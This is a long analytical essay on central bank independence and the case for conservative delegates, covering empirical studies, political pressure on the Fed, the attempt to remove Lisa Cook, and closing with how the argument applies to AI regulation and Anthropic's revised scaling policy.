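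Responsibility for bank bailouts needs to be divided between officials and politicians. If banks expect a rescue, they will take more risks, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect a levee. An official with a firm mandate may be better able to refuse. Officials are also better placed to judge which banks are sound and to lend to them against good security. But covering a bank's losses with public money transfers wealth from taxpayers to creditors, and elected ministers should make that decision openly. They may prefer not to, since politicians like to leave risky and unpopular tasks such as bailouts to someone else. Tucker observes that people associate the response to the Depression of the 1930s with President Roosevelt, but the response to the 2008 crisis with officials such as Ben Bernanke and Mario Draghi, who had never held elected office.

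Politicians should keep control of income tax, because setting the rates means deciding who pays for everyone else. Independent officials can still draft technical provisions and publish forecasts of what a tax cut would cost. These forecasts could restrain politicians considerably. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, politicians who face re-election spend money on particular groups to show that they share those groups' concerns. This widens the deficit when voters cannot see the spending's effect on it. If voters can see the deficit but do not know how inclined a politician is to spend, the prospect of re-election can instead encourage restraint.

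## What the record of independent central banks shows

If Rogoff was right, countries with independent, inflation-averse central banks should have lower inflation and more variable output. The table shows the size of both effects in the running example (λ = 1, k = 2, σ² = 4), with variability measured by the standard deviation.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Variability of inflation | Average output gap | Variability of output |
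|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government that shares the public's aims | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rogoff's best delegate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A delegate with the public's weights who aims only for normal output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row describes what Blinder thought sensible central bankers already do, and Walsh's penalty produces the same outcome. Both delegates would produce low average inflation, so low inflation alone cannot show that Rogoff's explanation is correct. Output variability is a better test, because only Rogoff's delegate increases it.

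### Scoring independence

Researchers measure legal independence by reading a central bank's statute and awarding points for each provision that limits politicians' influence over the bank. Two indices from the early 1990s dominated the research for years. One used 15 provisions and the other 16, but they had only nine in common.

Davide Romelli's newer index combines the two and adds further criteria, for a total of 42. It covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and runs from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). Gershenson, Akbal and colleagues (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Monetary Policy Effectiveness*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, describe its six parts:

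- **Governor and board:** terms longer than the electoral cycle, and dismissal only on objective grounds.
- **Monetary policy:** the right to set interest rates, and a clear procedure for disputes with the government.
- **Objectives:** a clear goal, with price stability first.
- **Lending to the government:** a ban or tight limits.
- **Finances:** rules on the bank's capital, budget and profits.
- **Reporting:** regular reports on policy, and audited accounts.

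Advanced economies scored 0.48 on average in the 1970s and 0.77 in 2018–2023. Developing countries rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

The index awards points for a law that puts price stability first, so a high score partly reflects a bias written into the mandate rather than independence. The index does not, however, measure the preferences of the person in charge.

Legal scores also leave room for judgement. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, found striking differences between indices for some central banks, even though most of the indices are based on the same original. Adam Posen, then a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, complained in *When central banks buy bonds* (2010) that early researchers had relied on long lists of legal attributes, as though independence could be finely calibrated. Japan is an awkward case for any such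 list. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* points out that Japan's central bank was among the least independent in law until the 1990s, yet it delivered stable prices.

### The early studies

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its index of independence covered both a bank's freedom to pursue its aims without government interference and its freedom to use its instruments. West Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest, had average inflation of about 3% between 1955 and 1988. New Zealand and Spain, which scored lowest, averaged about 8%. Across the whole sample, the negative correlation between independence and inflation was almost perfect, according to SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023). Inflation was also steadier in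 countries with more independent banks. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment.

The result seemed to show a benefit without a drawback, and governments were soon rewriting their central bank laws. But in 1992 Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti added developing countries to the sample and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the advanced economies. They argued that a bank's actual independence also depends on informal arrangements with the government and on factors such as the quality of its research department. As a rough measure of actual independence, they counted how often a country replaced its central bank governor. In developing countries, frequent replacement was associated with high inflation.

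Turnover is also an imperfect measure. High inflation may itself cause turnover if a government sacks the governor over it. An obedient governor may stay for decades, and one later study found that governors who belong to the ruling party last longer. Gershenson and colleagues cite a study of 82 developing countries in the 1980s in which the link between turnover and inflation disappeared once the researchers left out countries with very high inflation. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu later separated changes of governor by reason. Inflation rose when a government removed a governor early or installed an ally, but not after a routine replacement at the end of a term. Turnover therefore seems informative, although a simple count includes a good deal of noise.

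### Posen's objection

A society that hates inflation may both vote for governments that avoid it and choose to protect its central bank's independence. Independence and low inflation would then appear together even if independence had no effect on inflation.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that the financial sector is the most prominent group opposed to inflation. He attributed differences among countries in both central bank independence and inflation from 1950 to 1989 to how effectively that sector could press its views. If he was right, a country that copies the Bundesbank's statute but lacks a similar lobby to support it may get no lasting fall in inflation.

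In work that Nagel cites as an early direct comparison, Campillo and Miron examined how much central bank laws explained differences in inflation between countries, compared with features such as openness to trade and the government's need for revenue. They found that independence mattered relatively little. This result weakens the evidence from the early correlations, but it does not settle the matter, because a comparison of countries at one time cannot show what would happen if one of them changed its law.

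In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), Klomp and de Haan carried out a meta-regression of 59 studies, treating each published estimate as a data point to find out why the estimates differ. They found significant publication bias, meaning that results in favour of independence were more likely to be published. A genuine effect of independence on inflation remained after they allowed for this bias. In an earlier version of the paper, they also warned that studies relating inflation to independence without other variables gave biased estimates.

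Central bank independence can have a real average effect without benefiting every country. In a separate study of more than 100 countries, Klomp and de Haan let the effect vary by country and found it significant in only a minority.

In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors argued that reform should help most in countries where leaders face moderate restraints. Unrestrained leaders can ignore a law making the central bank independent, and where courts and legislatures already restrain leaders firmly, policy was probably not very bad to begin with. Their evidence broadly fitted this pattern. They also described a "seesaw effect", in which a government that can no longer misuse monetary policy turns to another tool, such as public spending.

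### What happened after reforms

Romelli's index records 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. With so many changes, researchers can compare the same country before and after a reform, so any lasting national dislike of inflation doesn't affect the comparison.

Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, modelled each year's inflation in 134 countries using the previous year's central bank independence score, inflation over the previous four years, and economic conditions such as public debt. They also allowed for fixed differences between countries and for events that affected every country in a given year. Controlling for past inflation matters because governments often reform their central banks after unusually high inflation, which might have fallen anyway.

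Inflation is persistent, so a reform's effects build up. In advanced economies about 65% of a change in inflation carries over to later years. If β is the immediate effect and ω the share that carries over, the eventual effect is

β/(1 − ω)

which for advanced economies is nearly three times the immediate one. A rise in the index from 0.25 to 0.75 eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and by about 10.2 points in developing ones. Almost all of this arrives within ten years.

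A normal reform raises the index by much less than this, about 0.05. For a reform of that size, the estimates imply a long-run fall of roughly 0.3 points in an advanced economy and 0.9 points in a developing one. Given the paper's standard errors, the 3.7 could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 6, and the 10.2 anything from about 2 to 18, so it is not clear that developing countries gain more.

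Other researchers disagree about which countries benefit most. Gershenson and colleagues found the strongest relationship in advanced economies. Nagel cites two further studies that split their samples the same way, one of which found an effect only in developing countries and the other only in advanced ones. There is more agreement on the size of the effect. Gershenson and colleagues found that inflation was 0.5–0.8 points lower four years after an increase of 0.033 in the index.

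*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a European Central Bank paper by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, examines how reform might work by measuring its effect on excess money growth, which is the growth of the money supply minus the growth of real output. Larger-than-average reforms reduced excess money growth by about 2–3% after ten years, and the effect was still visible after twenty. Reversals increased it. The benefits came mainly from reforms before 2000, and were significant in democracies but not in autocracies. They were also larger where public debt exceeded 90% of national income, which makes sense if heavily indebted governments are the most tempted to print money.

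Comparing a country with itself does not fully answer Posen, because a public that has recently turned against inflation might demand both a new law and tighter policy. To get around this, Jung and colleagues used only the part of each reform that they could predict from the independence of neighbouring central banks. They reasoned that a neighbour's law may put pressure on a country to reform but should not affect its inflation directly. That assumption is open to doubt, because dislike of inflation can spread across a region just as laws do, and a neighbour's stable prices affect the cost of imports. Athanasopoulos and colleagues obtained similar results with a related method. Itai Agur looked at timing and found that in advanced economies reform came before falling inflation rather than after it.

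None of these methods is decisive, but they have different weaknesses and mostly support the same conclusion. Eijffinger and de Haan conclude that most recent studies of legal changes link greater independence to lower inflation. Accounting for Posen's objection has reduced the estimated effect but not eliminated it.

The delay is harder to reconcile with Rogoff's model, in which the public knows the delegate's preferences and expected inflation therefore drops on the day of the appointment. A lag of ten years suggests that people wait to see what the bank does. Similarly, Posen compared 17 OECD countries in 1998 and found that bringing inflation down reduced output at least as much where the central bank was more independent. The loss should have been smaller there if independence alone had persuaded people to expect low inflation.

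### The inflation of 2021–2023

Inflation passed 9% in the United States and 10% in the euro area in 2022, under two of the world's most independent central banks. This does not refute Rogoff, because his best delegate also lets inflation rise after a bad shock, by about a quarter of the shock in the running example.

The episode exposed a problem that Rogoff's model leaves out. Gershenson and colleagues note that many central banks faced criticism for raising interest rates too late, and that supply and demand shocks were hard to tell apart at the time. In Rogoff's model, the delegate observes the shock correctly and chooses how to respond. But an official who wrongly expects inflation to fade will respond too little, however much they dislike inflation.

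Comparing rich countries reveals little about independence, because nearly all of them now have high scores. Scores vary more in the Middle East and Central Asia, which Gershenson and colleagues examined. Most of the countries there with inflation targets, such as Armenia and Georgia, had returned to their pre-pandemic inflation rates by mid-2024. Countries with neither a target nor a fixed exchange rate had not, on average, and they also had the lowest independence scores. But some of their governments also borrowed heavily from their countries' banks, and several countries with fixed exchange rates held prices down with subsidies.

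Egypt and Pakistan show that a new law can achieve little by itself. Egypt modernised its central bank law in 2020, and inflation was still 27% in June 2024. Pakistan strengthened its law in 2022, and inflation reached 38% the following May. Pakistan's inflation returned to its pre-pandemic level within about a year, after the central bank raised interest rates sharply. In both countries, high government debt may have made the central bank slow to act.

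Whether people expected inflation to last is a better test than how high it peaked. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. It separated governors appointed through a routine process from those appointed for political motives, such as a government's wish for lower interest rates. An inflation surprise of one point raised forecasts of inflation three years ahead by 0.06 points under routine governors and by 0.16 points under political ones. These figures cover the whole period, not only the recent surge, but they suggest that forecasters trusted the routine governors more to bring inflation back down.

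### Was it the independence or the bias?

Rogoff's argument needs a central bank that is both independent and more conservative about inflation than the public. In Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's version of the model, independence and this extra conservatism affect the outcome only through their product. A study that measures independence alone therefore does not show whether independent officials dislike inflation more than the public does or merely have more freedom from elections.

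In principle, one can infer a central bank's preferences from its results. In Rogoff's model, the variability of inflation divided by the variability of output equals λ′, the delegate's weight on output. This ratio is 1 in the top and bottom rows of this section's table and 0.31 in the middle row. Grégory Levieuge and Yannick Lucotte built an index of conservatism on this kind of comparison in *A Simple Empirical Measure of Central Banks' Conservatism* (2014). But the ratio also depends on which shocks a country suffers. And researchers cannot use such an index to test whether conservative banks make output less stable, because it already counts unstable output as a sign of conservatism.

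Christopher Adolph's *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) found lower inflation under central bankers who had worked in private finance than under those who had come up through government. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a study of Federal Reserve votes with a similar result, in which members who had previously worked in government or at the Fed leaned towards lower interest rates. Rogoff had told Canzoneri that a principal could sort candidates by career, and Adolph's results suggest this works. They also support Friedman's worry about closeness to bankers. Adolph thought some officials keep inflation low partly because they hope to return to a bank, and such officials may favour banks in other ways.

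Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan showed in 2021 that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee were also influenced by the inflation they had lived through. Those who had experienced more of it forecast higher inflation and were more inclined to vote for higher interest rates. The effect on forecasts points to belief bias, which Rogoff's model does not cover, even though the votes look like conservatism. These members may have thought inflation more likely without disliking it more than others did.

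The most direct measure is how forecasters expect a governor to respond to inflation. Bolhuis and colleagues compared forecasts of inflation with forecasts of interest rates. For each extra percentage point of expected inflation, forecasters expected a routine governor to set interest rates 0.73 points higher and a political one about 0.49 points higher. In Rogoff's terms, forecasters believed that political governors put less weight on inflation.

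After the announcement of a political change of governor, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while, but forecasts of long-run growth did not change. This is close to what Barro and Gordon's model predicts when a less conservative official takes over unexpectedly, and it is some of the best evidence that the temptation behind the inflation bias exists.

A political governor is usually both less conservative and less independent, so the average effect of appointing one does not show how much each trait matters. Bolhuis and colleagues divided political governors into orthodox ones, who used conventional tools and kept their distance from the finance ministry, and unorthodox ones. Forecasts of long-run inflation rose by about one point within two years of an unorthodox governor's appointment, but did not rise after an orthodox one's. So the governor's approach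 seems to matter, as well as political interference. However, the classification used press reports from the governor's whole term, so journalists may have called some governors unorthodox because inflation had already risen.

The same study found no relationship between the legal index and how often a country's governors changed for political reasons. A principal will learn more about a delegate's independence from how the last few delegates got and lost the job than from the statute.

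### The missing stabilisation cost

Rogoff's second prediction, that output will be less stable, has little empirical support, as the results of Alesina and Summers already suggested. Rogoff's delegate should also make inflation steadier, but the evidence for this is mixed. The early studies found that inflation was steadier under independent banks, but Gershenson and colleagues found no significant relationship.

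The harm could exist but be hard to detect, because the sample has only sixteen countries and they face different shocks. Many shocks also involve no trade-off between stabilizing inflation and stabilizing output. When households suddenly spend less, output and inflation fall together, so a central bank that cares only about inflation will cut interest rates, which also supports output. A conservative delegate does harm only after shocks that push the two in opposite directions, such as a jump in the price of oil.

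The comparison could even be misleading if countries had followed Rogoff's advice, because his rule gives the most conservative delegates to the countries with the smallest shocks. In the running example, the standard deviation of output under the best delegate is about 0.9 when σ² = 1 and about 2.6 when σ² = 16. The most conservative banks would then be in the countries with the steadiest output, even though each bank had made its own country's output less steady. This is probably not the main explanation, because Eijffinger and Hoeberichts found no significant link between the size of a country's shocks and its bank's independence.

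In 1995 Alberto Alesina and Roberta Gatti proposed another explanation, that politicians cause some of the instability in output. If two parties want different rates of inflation and people sign wage contracts before an election, inflation will differ from what they expected whichever party wins, and output will rise or fall accordingly. An independent bank removes this source of variation. In the running example, Rogoff's best delegate adds 1.33 to the variance of output. An election every four years would add as much if it left inflation about 2.3 points above or below expectations for a year. That is a large surprise, but not absurd for the 1970s.

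The remaining possibility is that independent central bankers are not the people Rogoff described. They may aim only for normal output, as Blinder recommended, or be more patient than politicians, as McCallum's later argument would require. The record on average inflation and the variability of output fits such officials at least as well as it fits the ones Rogoff described.

The findings on careers and on political governors still show that personal attitudes to inflation affect policy, but not that officials had to neglect output to keep inflation low. A principal can therefore be fairly confident that a protected delegate with a clear goal will reduce inflation, but less confident that the delegate needs unusual priorities. Extreme priorities could still be harmful. Few central banks have ever acted on them, so the record contains little information about how such a bank would respond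 to a severe supply shock.

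## Keeping the delegate independent after the appointment

A government that appoints a conservative central banker also has to not interfere with that person's decisions. McCallum objected that a government unable to keep a promise about inflation may not keep a promise not to interfere either. Both promises become inconvenient once people have fixed their wages.

### The price of breaking the promise

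In Jensen's model of this objection, the government can go back on the delegation at a fixed cost. The same idea applies to a biased delegate in the running example (λ = 1, k = 2). In a year without a shock, a delegate with output weight λ′ delivers inflation of 2λ′, which is what people expected. By then the government would prefer 1 + λ′, and taking over would reduce the public's loss that year by

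(1 − λ′)²

The delegate keeps the job only if removal costs the government at least this much. The cost must be at least about 0.48 to protect Rogoff's best delegate, with λ′ = 0.31, and at least 1 to protect a zealot. If removal costs only 0.25, the most conservative delegate who can survive has λ′ = 0.5. Average inflation is then 1, half the original inflation bias.

McCallum was right that delegation cannot create commitment by itself, but a promise not to dismiss the central banker is riskier for a government to break than a promise to keep inflation low. A government that runs monetary policy itself can let inflation drift upwards without announcing anything, whereas a dismissal is public, and voters, wage-setters and investors can punish it, as Lohmann argued.

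Rogoff saw that a slow removal process also protects the delegate. If removing a central banker takes longer than wage contracts last, people will have signed new contracts that allow for higher inflation by the time the banker is gone, so the government gets the inflation without the extra output.

McCallum's objection still largely holds where one party controls the legislature and the courts are weak. The replies to it also assume that leaders weigh the costs sensibly. A president who faces an election in six months may try to remove the central banker when any patient government would not.

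### Making up for weak protection with more bias

Interference usually stops short of dismissal. Suppose that the delegate has a share δ of the say over policy and the government has the remaining 1 − δ. If policy reflects a weighted average of their priorities, the effective weight on output is

δλ′ + (1 − δ)λ

The table shows how far a more conservative delegate can offset the interference when λ = 1, k = 2 and σ² = 4. The best effective weight for these values is 0.31.

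| Delegate's share δ | Best delegate's weight λ′ | Effective weight | Average inflation | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 3.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 3.47 |
| 0.69 | 0 (a zealot) | 0.31 | 0.6 | 3.47 |
| 0.5 | 0 (a zealot) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.61 |
| 0.25 | 0 (a zealot) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4.15 |

Once the delegate's share falls below about 0.69, even a zealot cannot bring the effective weight down to 0.31. But the loss rises slowly at first, and a zealot with a share of one half still delivers about nine tenths of the improvement that Rogoff's best delegate would.

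Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's version of the trade-off has no such limit, because their delegate's dislike of inflation can grow until it outweighs any share the government has. In the formula above, a delegate can do no more than ignore output. The limit is more realistic for a committee that votes, where a member who feels strongly still has only one vote. Where the limit falls depends on how the two sides compromise. If they settle on a weighted average of their preferred inflation rates, a zealot is enough as long as δ is at least about 0.53.

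Using bias to make up for weak protection is risky because δ can change after the appointment. A principal who expects to interfere half the time might appoint a zealot. If a court then bars the government from interfering at all, the public's average loss is 4.0. If the principal instead overestimates the protection and appoints a delegate with λ′ = 0.31 who turns out to have only half the say, average inflation is 1.3 and the loss is 3.9. It is therefore better to settle how much protection the delegate will have before choosing the person.

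### What happens when a president leans on the central bank

The most detailed evidence on interference without dismissal comes from *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026). Drechsel searched the minute-by-minute presidential schedules held in presidential libraries for 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, nearly all of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts, while Bill Clinton had six.

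Presidents also talk to the Fed for innocent reasons, such as asking for advice in a recession, so the number of contacts does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore relies on one episode in which the motive is well documented. Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and pressed Fed chair Arthur Burns, a friend and fellow Republican, for them. The two had 17 contacts in each of the last two quarters of 1971, and Burns reportedly gave in.

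Drechsel uses a statistical model to predict contacts, interest rates, prices and other economic variables each quarter from their recent past. Surprises that combine more contact, lower interest rates and higher prices count as political pressure. Drechsel also requires that pressure be the largest cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971.

Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point at first and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Six months of pressure half as intense as Nixon's raises prices by about 7% over a decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Drechsel finds little sign that pressure raises output, and no effect on unemployment. Most of the episodes occurred under Nixon, Ford and Carter, with some under Lyndon Johnson.

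The method assumes that prices rise at first, so only the size and persistence of the increase count as findings. It makes no such assumption about output, so the lack of a boom is more informative. Other events in 1971, including the end of the dollar's link to gold, could also explain the result. To check this, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock for that year without using the contacts, and prices rose only briefly. Adding Johnson's pressure on the Fed as a second known episode produced similar results.

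An ordinary cut in interest rates does raise output in the same model. Drechsel's explanation is that people can see a president pressuring the Fed and so expect higher inflation. Adding newspaper coverage of the pressure to the model makes the effect on prices larger. This fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which the government gains nothing from inflation that the public foresees. It fits less well with Bolhuis and colleagues' finding that growth rose for a while after political changes of governor, although a change of governor may surprise people more than a series of meetings.

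These results support the argument that publicity takes away the benefit of interference. They also show its limits, because presidents interfered anyway. Protection from dismissal did not stop Nixon, who had no need to dismiss Burns because Burns was willing to go along.

### How markets judge the pressure

If investors were certain that the Fed would ignore politicians, they would not change their interest rate forecasts in response to political demands. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, tested this using Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025. They had three language models classify the reports, and kept a classification only if at least two models agreed.

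Each public demand for easier policy lowered expected short-term interest rates by about one basis point (0.01 percentage points), equivalent to raising the probability of a cut at the next meeting by about four percentage points. The effect disappeared for rates expected more than three months ahead. Demands for tighter policy had no detectable effect. Leaving out Donald Trump's presidencies did not weaken the result.

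Politicians may ask for cuts when cuts are already likely. Baretti and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect depended on who sat on the Fed's board. It was larger when the board was politically aligned with the administration. An aligned board might be more obedient, but it might also agree with the president, in which case investors learn what the board already thinks from the president's statements. Either way, investors seem to believe that δ is slightly below 1 and that it depends on appointments.

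Baretti and colleagues also point out that central banks watch market forecasts when they set interest rates. If a president's demand lowers those forecasts, the demand could influence the decision without any official intending to give way, even if the law protects officials from dismissal.

Markets have reacted differently to Trump's pressure on the Fed since he returned to office in 2025. Nagel describes a study by two Bundesbank economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, who measured how markets moved around Trump's social media posts and selected press reports about the Fed. Yields on US government bonds fell, as they would if investors expected lower interest rates. But share prices also fell, the dollar weakened and the price of gold rose sharply. An earlier study had found that share prices rose after Trump's posts about monetary policy during his first term.

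Frankovic and Karau conclude that investors were worried about American institutions in general. They found no rise in expected inflation, and neither did Baretti and colleagues over the longer period. Drechsel did find an effect on inflation expectations, but only after a long delay, so a study of daily price movements could miss it. Or investors since the 1980s may have expected the Fed to win these disputes in the end. Frankovic and Karau's results are preliminary and come from a central bank, which has an interest in the conclusion.

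### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Fed's seven governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the law allows a president to remove one only "for cause". Before 2025, no president had ever fired a governor. On 25 August 2025, Trump told Lisa Cook, a Biden appointee, that she was dismissed. He accused her of having committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denied it and sued. She argued that his real motive was to get the lower interest rates he had repeatedly demanded.

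In September 2025, a district court ordered that Cook keep her post while the case continued. The Supreme Court upheld that order 5–4 on 29 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The majority held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can review a president's reasons. It did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or would justify her removal.

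The Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on the same day, by six votes to three. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The Court held that laws protecting the heads of such agencies from dismissal are unconstitutional, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it created many independent agencies.

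Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both opinions, exempted the Fed because of its history. The first Congress set up a national bank to maintain a sound currency and put it under directors who answered only to private shareholders. A second bank was similarly independent. Roberts saw the Fed as their successor, doing work that the executive branch had not traditionally done. He also observed, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026), that "ruinous financial panics" followed when the country abandoned an independent bank.

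This reasoning does not depend on time inconsistency. An agency could face the temptation that Rogoff described and still not qualify, because it has no counterpart from the 1790s. That matters for any new regulator, including one for AI.

The exemption may also be less secure than it looks. Only one of the four dissenters, Clarence Thomas, argued that the Fed's protection might itself be unconstitutional. The others objected mainly that the Court had decided too much too early, but Amy Coney Barrett also saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court left open how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors have this protection. The Fed also regulates banks, and this looks much more like an ordinary agency's work than setting interest rates does. Tucker worries about central banks accumulating powers, and in the United States each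 new regulatory task could also weaken the Fed's legal claim to an exemption.

The majority also left "cause" largely undefined. It rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough, and Cook's narrower definition as too strict. The threshold is "substantial" and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

A footnote in the ruling suggested that Trump could try again if he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond. In October 2026 the White House set up a committee of inquiry consisting of Trump's chief economic adviser and two other people he had chosen for senior posts. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). In mid-November she refused to attend a hearing planned for December, although the administration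 had threatened to go ahead without her and count her absence against her (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*). She was still a governor then, almost fifteen months after Trump first tried to fire her.

### Which protections held

Cook and Slaughter both had legal protection against dismissal without cause, and lower courts ruled for both. While their cases were under way, Cook kept working but Slaughter did not, because the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating Slaughter. The government had argued that Cook, too, should wait until the end of the case for a remedy, which would probably have been back pay. That would have compensated her but would not have protected monetary policy while she was out of office. A principal who wants a removal clause to work should therefore let the delegate stay in office until a court has decided.

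The Fed's voting rules also limited what a president could gain by removing one person. Seven governors and five presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks vote on interest rates, and the US president does not appoint the regional bank presidents. In November 2026 Trump's appointees had three of the twelve votes, according to 中财网's *新美联储通讯社”：特朗普“掌控美联储”计划迎最大障碍* (2026), a Chinese digest of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Stephen Miran, an earlier Trump appointee, voted for easier policy at all six meetings he attended, and another official supported him only once.

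The Federal Reserve's regional presidents need the board's approval to stay in their jobs, so a U.S. president whose appointees hold a majority on the board could eventually replace them as well. In December 2025 the board voted unanimously to reappoint regional presidents early. *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move* (Ma, 2025) presents the decision as protection against Trump's influence.

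Other protections depended on individuals' choices. Jerome Powell's term as chair ended on 15 May 2026, but his term as a governor runs until January 2028. Former chairs usually leave the board, and Powell's departure would have given Trump another seat to fill. NTD's *Jerome Powell to Remain on Fed Board* (2026) reported that Powell had planned to retire, but said the legal actions against him had left him "no choice" but to stay for a time.

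The main legal action was a Justice Department criminal investigation into the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters and Powell's testimony about it. A federal judge found in March 2026 that the investigation was part of an improper campaign to force interest rates down, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026). The department planned to appeal but dropped the case in April. By then Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, was blocking Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice for the next chair, until the investigation ended. Fortune (2026) reported that Tillis withdrew his opposition two days after it did.

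The removal clause had no bearing on this investigation. A government that cannot dismiss an official may still be able to investigate them, and the official faces worry and legal risk even if never charged. Some officials would resign or give in. The courts and the Senate stopped the pressure on Powell, but only after months, and the Senate's part depended on one member of the president's own party. None of the protections prevented the market reactions that Frankovic and Karau measured.

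With Warsh as chair, the Fed nevertheless went against the president's wishes and raised interest rates in September 2026, the first increase in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). Trump stood by Warsh and blamed the rest of the board. It is hard to tell from this how independent Warsh is, because a chair whose allies have only three votes cannot impose a cut.

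### Replacing the delegate by waiting

A government that cannot remove a delegate can wait for the term to end and appoint someone more obliging. According to Nagel, Vasso Ioannidou and three co-authors found that central bank laws have become stronger in many countries since 1980, while the appointment of governors has become more political. Political appointments weaken the link between legal independence and low inflation.

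A removal clause can even make the problem worse, because it protects a compliant appointee from the next government as firmly as it protects a conservative one. The stronger the protection, the more the government's choice of appointee matters. Rogoff assumes in his model that the government wants to choose well. That is plausible when a government is setting up a central bank for the long term, but less so when it is filling a vacancy shortly before an election.

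Long, staggered terms slow this route because a single government can normally fill only a few seats. Requiring a second body to approve appointments makes it harder still. After the November 2026 elections, Irwin (2026) judged in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* that a Democratic Senate would probably reject any nominee it considered too close to the administration. Even if Trump removed Cook, the new Senate could leave her seat empty. An approval requirement works this well only when the approving body is willing to oppose the government, and a long stand-off would leave the board short of members.

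## Do decisions about AI risk fit the case for a biased delegate?

Suppose a government has to choose who will decide whether companies may release powerful AI models. It could appoint people who share the public's priorities, or it could create a safety-leaning body, meaning one that puts more weight on avoiding harm, or thinks harm more probable, than the public does. Rogoff's argument supports the second choice only if unbiased regulators would give in to a temptation that a biased body would resist. The central bank precedent also relies on conditions that AI may not meet, such as a result as easy to check as the inflation rate.

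### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a policy that listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment.

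Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced it, blames a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

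The company's announcement gave further reasons. Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place. For example, a RAND report described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

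The old commitment had some features of a time-inconsistent plan. Its benefits came early. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards. The main sacrifice would come later, when a model crossed a threshold and the company had to stop. By then, the company would already have had most of the benefits of making the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic.

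New information could explain the same decision. Karnofsky thinks the unilateral commitment was a mistake from the start, and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. An early outline by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have let a company continue in some circumstances if less careful rivals were racing ahead. Anyone who discovers that a rule is badly designed has good reason to change it, but outsiders cannot easily tell a justified revision from a broken promise. Alesina and Stella described the same difficulty for a central bank whose shocks the public cannot see. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

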